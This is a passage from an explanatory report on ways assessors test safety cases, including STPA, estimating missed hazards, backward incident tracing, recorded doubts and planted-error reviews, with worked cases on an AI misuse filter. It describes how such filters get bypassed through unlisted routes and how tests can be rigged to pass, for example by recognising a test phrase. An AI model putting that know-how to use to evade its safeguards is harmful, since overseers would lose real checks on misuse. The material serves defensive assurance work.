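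*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, describes a similar test on an American reactor design. Only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident, which the analysts hadn't been told about. However, the account comes from an introduction to STPA by Leveson and colleagues. The review also cites a study of a Canadian reactor's shutdown system, in which STPA found more hazards than FMEA but none that was particularly significant.

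The evidence supports using STPA as a second method, especially for software and the people who work with it, but not treating an STPA list as complete.

#### Cost, and how STPA becomes a formality

A useful analysis takes months. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Had they found the defects earlier, Google would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas and Van Houdt add that a team needs an experienced leader, usually someone who has worked on large STPA projects for years.

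STPA also produces tables, and a team can fill in every cell without noticing that its diagram leaves somebody out. The diagram in the warfarin experiment left somebody out in this way. The fourth step is the hardest to check. In the slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a stricter version of it, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

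Developers have a reason to avoid the method. The regulators in the FAA project observed that a company that finds new concerns through better analysis may only delay its own approval by sharing them. An assessor who does the analysis independently doesn't have to wait for the company to share its findings.

There is little evidence for AI. Mylius notes that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. He works through one scenario on paper, in which an AI agent does research inside a company. This shows that STPA can be applied to a frontier AI system, but not that it would find more hazards in a live one. Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work. That would save effort but also make it easier to fill a table with plausible entries that nobody has thought about.

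### Estimating what both lists missed

*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a project on certifying software for the US defence research agency DARPA, starts the requirements process with a list of hazards and an argument that the list is exhaustive. An assessor can get some evidence for or against such an argument by comparing two hazard lists compiled independently.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists.

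- Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards.
- The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%.
- If it also found 60% of all the hazards there are, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40.
- That leaves 40 − 36 = 4 hazards that neither team found.

As with the warfarin lists, this estimate is too low if both teams notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the obscure ones.

Suppose instead that 17 hazards are so obvious that both teams find all of them, and another 91 are obscure. The first team has a one-in-seven chance of finding each obscure hazard, so it finds about 13. The second has a one-in-thirteen chance and finds about 7. On average, one obscure hazard is on both lists. The teams would again report 30 and 24 hazards, with 18 in common, but the system would have 108 hazards, 72 of them on neither list.

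The same calculation for the car braking system gives a total of between 35 and 36 hazards, of which the two analysts found 30. Neither analyst listed any hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But the system warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver doesn't respond, so a driver misunderstanding the warning seems worth listing as a hazard. If both analysts overlooked hazards of this kind, the calculation couldn't reveal the omission.

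An assessor should therefore treat the 4 as a rough minimum, although the estimate can also be too high, for example if the teams divide the system between them and so have little overlap. The figure is also easy to manipulate. If the second team copies 24 hazards from the first team's list, the overlap is complete and the estimated number of missed hazards falls to zero.

### Tracing backwards from an incident

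Assessors usually read a matrix from hazard to test. They can also start from something that went wrong:

1. Choose an incident at the developer, at a competitor or in another industry.
2. Before opening the matrix, write the row that should have prevented it, with the hazard, its cause, a requirement and a test.
3. Look for that row in the version of the matrix from before the incident, since somebody may have added it afterwards.
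4. Record what was wrong. The row may have been missing, or it may have had a weak requirement, a narrow test or an outdated link.
5. Look for other rows with the same weakness.

The reconstruction of the four insulin pump recalls used only the first two steps, because the manufacturers' matrices needed for the third are confidential. Leveson's approach has its own accident analysis method, CAST, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) presents as the counterpart of STPA.

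Backward tracing also gives an assessor a rough measure of how many real problems the list anticipated, which the usual traceability score can't provide. If a developer's January list covers only three of the ten incidents in the following year, a traceability score of 100% means little. The measure is still biased, because people notice some kinds of failure more than others and the worst hazard may not have caused an incident yet.

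Hindsight is the main weakness, because after almost any accident a missing row seems obvious. The organisers of the FAA project reduced this problem by having the teams finish their analyses before learning what had gone wrong in service. An assessor can do the same by completing the independent hazard list before opening the incident file.

Tracing one incident may take only a few days if the records are available. However, a company can formally complete the exercise by adding a row that covers only the exact failure that occurred. After Omnipod was recalled for ignoring a decimal point, a row that tested ".2" would have looked like a proper response but would not have covered a decimal comma. The fifth step matters most for this reason, and is also the easiest to skip. AI developers have investigated their own incidents, but no published study appears to show whether tracing backwards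 helps assessors find more gaps in AI safety documents.

### Recording the doubts that would defeat a claim

A safety case usually presents the evidence for its claims. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend also searching systematically for reasons to disbelieve each claim, which they call "defeaters", and recording them.

Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, and others are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support it. For example, one claim might be that the pump's alarm always gives 30 minutes' warning before the battery runs out. If an old battery ran out only 12 minutes after the alarm, that would contradict the claim. If the engineers tested only new batteries, the claim could still be true, but their test would be much weaker evidence for it.

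The developer then has three ways to deal with each doubt:

- Defeat it with evidence, for example by testing old batteries.
- Mitigate it by changing the system, perhaps with an alarm that measures the battery's condition.
- Accept it openly as a remaining risk.

A finished safety case keeps the doubts its authors have answered, so a later reader can check the answers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains why this is useful even for careful engineers, who all question their own arguments but often leave the questions out of the document. The doubts can concern people as well as equipment, for example whether personal bias has affected the case.

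The method also addresses Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how assurance case authors look for defeaters by writing counterclaims and whole counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. An engineer told to prove that the battery alarm is inadequate will probably ask about old batteries sooner than one told to prove that it works.

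#### When the list of doubts becomes another checklist

Some engineers measure confidence by counting resolved doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives this count beside the total number of doubts, such as 19 out of 20. Resolving more doubts should raise confidence, but the score doesn't define by how much.

This score has the same flaw as complete traceability, because it leaves out doubts that nobody wrote down. A team can list 20 easy doubts and answer them all. Another team may list 20, answer 19 and leave open the one that would invalidate the claim, which would make its score worse but its document more useful.

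A team can also stop examining a doubt by accepting it, as the Nimrod project team did when it rated the hot-duct hazard "Tolerable". An assessor should pick the most serious accepted doubts and ask who accepted each one and what evidence would have changed that decision. Having someone outside the team add a few doubts also helps, since the team may be unable to see the worst ones.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a worked example for AI. An existing argument about cyberattacks included the claim that monitoring would detect all novel attacks within a day. A doubt was recorded against that claim, but the argument's writers hadn't said whether they would resolve or accept it. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the top-level claim fails. But Assurance 2.0 leaves its users to decide how much remaining doubt is too much.

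Writing doubts down takes little effort, although answering them can be a lot of work. The published work is mainly explanations and examples, and no trial appears to have tested whether developers who record doubts build safer systems, in AI or elsewhere.

### Checking that the safeguard works in the live system

Some false claims survive any amount of careful reading, like the one about the Nimrod's fire suppression system. For a filter on an AI model, the equivalent check has four steps:

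1. Find every route by which a request can reach the model. Billing records and network logs are better sources than the safety team's diagram, which may omit the same routes as the safety case.
2. Send a harmless test message that the filter should block through each route.
3. Confirm that the filter blocked it, that the system logged it and that an alert reached somebody who would act on it.
4. Repeat the check without warning, and after every significant change.

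Sending the test message takes almost no effort. Most of the work is getting permission to send it and finding all the routes. Checks like this would probably have exposed both failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

The check becomes a formality if the company arranges for the test to succeed. Engineers might program the filter to recognise a specific test phrase, or run the test only on the main route. Similarly, pressing the button on a smoke alarm can show that the horn works without showing that smoke can reach the sensor.

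#### What 300 good results prove

An assessor who sends a test message on each route will find a filter that is completely off, but may miss one that fails occasionally, for example when the servers are busy. To find occasional failures, the assessor can sample real requests.

Suppose an assessor picks 300 requests at random from all the traffic and finds that every one reached the filter. If 1% of requests were bypassing it, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the bypass rate is below about 1%. When no sampled request bypasses the filter, dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit.

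For a service with 100 million requests a day, 1% is a million requests. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take a sample of about 30,000, which is practical if a computer can do the checking. These figures cover only whether a request reached the filter, not whether the filter then made the right decision.

The calculation fails if the sample isn't random. The worst mistake would be to take the 300 requests from the filter's own log, because every request in that log reached the filter. The result would be 300 out of 300 even if half the traffic bypassed it. Taking all 300 from the public app would be nearly as bad, because the 1% limit would then apply only to the app, and the bypass rate on a contractors' platform could still be 100%.

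Even a random sample can miss a small route. If an unfiltered route carries 0.5% of the traffic, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 sampled requests came from it. The assessor needs both test messages and a random sample, because a test message reveals when a small route has no filter at all, while a large random sample is better at finding occasional failures on a busy route.

### Reopening the argument when the system changes

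A safety argument can be right on the day somebody signs it and wrong a month later, as happened when Boeing extended MCAS.

The remedy is to record what each claim depends on. The claim about the pump's battery might depend on the battery model, the motor and the alarm setting. When any of these changes, the claim goes back to "open" until somebody reviews it. Its linked test results stay in the file but no longer count as current evidence.

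Software can do part of this. Shankar and colleagues built a tool that monitors the claims and evidence as a design evolves, and they tried their approach on the part of a small drone's software that detects failures and recovers from them. Such a tool can flag evidence that no longer matches the program, but it can't flag an effect that nobody has recorded, such as a wider tube changing the pump's dose.

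The main difficulty is the time reviews take. If a company makes 200 changes a week and each review takes half an hour, that adds up to 100 hours a week. Companies will add a box marked "no effect on safety", and busy engineers will tick it. An assessor can pick 20 recent changes at random and work out independently which claims each one affects. If the company has reopened no claims in a year of constant changes, its engineers are probably ticking the box without thinking.

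AI developers already update their risk reports when they release much more capable models. But a new route or an altered setting can matter just as much as a new model. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often AI developers reopen a claim, or how often doing so changes the conclusion.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The methods so far test the system or the developer's argument. An assessor can also test the people who review that argument, by giving them a document with known mistakes:

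1. Somebody who won't take part in the review copies the safety case, plants ten errors in the copy and keeps a sealed list of them.
2. The reviewers know that some documents contain planted errors, but not which ones.
3. After the review, the organiser counts how many of the ten they found.
4. The organiser destroys the altered copy, so that no planted error ends up in the real file.

Shankar and colleagues judge a safety argument partly by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws. An assessor can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. If some are errors of form and others are errors of substance, the results also show which of the two the reviewers are checking.

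| Planted error | What a reviewer has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| A missing test result | Look for empty cells |
| A link between two unrelated items | Read both items |
| A false statement about the equipment | Look at the equipment |
| A deleted hazard | Know what could go wrong |

Reviewers who find every missing result but none of the false statements are doing a compliance audit, whatever their contract calls it.

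The score also helps estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose the reviewers find six of the ten planted errors and 12 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60% of them, so there were about 20 in total and about eight remain. This estimate is rough because only ten errors were planted. The reviewers' true success rate could be between 26% and 88%, so the total number of genuine errors could be between about 14 and 46.

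Other fields also test checkers by planting errors for them to find. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, and medical journals have sent reviewers papers with deliberate mistakes, most of which the reviewers missed. The Nimrod safety case was an accidental test of this kind because its errors were unintended, and its independent adviser failed to catch them.

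Preparing a document with planted errors may take an expert a few days. The exercise becomes a formality if the errors are spelling mistakes, or if reviewers learn to look only for the usual kinds. The closest published example in AI is Anthropic's test of monitoring software on three incidents the company already knew about. No published test appears to have measured whether human reviewers of an AI safety case can find planted errors.

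### An invented claim: "the misuse filter covers all traffic"

Suppose an AI developer makes this claim about a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. A compliance auditor and a substantive assessor could both read the claim word by word, but they would ask different questions.

| Part of the claim | Compliance audit | Substantive assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "Misuse" | Is there an approved definition? | Does it include a dangerous request split into several innocent-looking ones? |
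| "Filter" | Did the filter pass its tests before release? | How many dangerous requests does it miss, including those in other languages? |
| "Covers" | Do the records show that the filter is switched on? | Does it block a test message today, or only log it? |
| "All" | Does every route on the company's diagram have a link to the filter? | Which routes are missing from the diagram? |
| "Traffic" | Does the written policy say what counts as traffic? | Does it include staff, contractors, business partners and other AI models? |

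Suppose the company passes the audit. It has an approved definition, a good test report and a diagram of five routes, each with a link to the filter.

The assessor asks how many requests the company's models answered the previous day and how many of those the filter examined. The models answered 10,000,000, but the filter examined only 9,970,000. The other 30,000 came through a sixth route, which a business partner uses to try out new models. The assessor sends a test message through that route and gets an answer. This shows that the claim that the filter examines every request is false, and the assessor did not have to judge any arguments to establish it.

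If the two numbers had matched and the company had counted every model, the assessor would have had good evidence that the filter examined all of that day's traffic. The harder questions about the filter's accuracy would have remained. The audit would still have been useful, because its diagram gives the assessor five routes to test and something to compare with the billing records.

The other methods apply to the same claim, with varying support from experience in AI.

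| Method | What the assessor would do | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hazard analysis | List everyone who can send a request or change the filter's settings | One worked scenario on paper |
| Backward tracing | Look for a row that would have caught the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms | Incidents to start from, but no test of the method |
| Recorded doubts | Add "one setting can switch off both blocking and logging", and ask for an answer | Worked examples only |
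| Live check | Compare the two counts and test every route | Two disclosed failures that it would probably have caught, but no published trial |
| Reopening the argument | Treat the claim as open whenever somebody adds a route | Developers update their reports, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Planted errors | Delete one route from a copy of the diagram and see whether reviewers notice | None for human reviewers |

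An assessor with only a few days should start with the live check, because it is quick and gives a clear answer. The independent hazard analysis takes longer but is better for finding safeguards the company needs but doesn't have. If the company won't provide the counts or allow a test message, the assessor should report that nobody outside the company has verified the claim, even if every document supporting it is in order.
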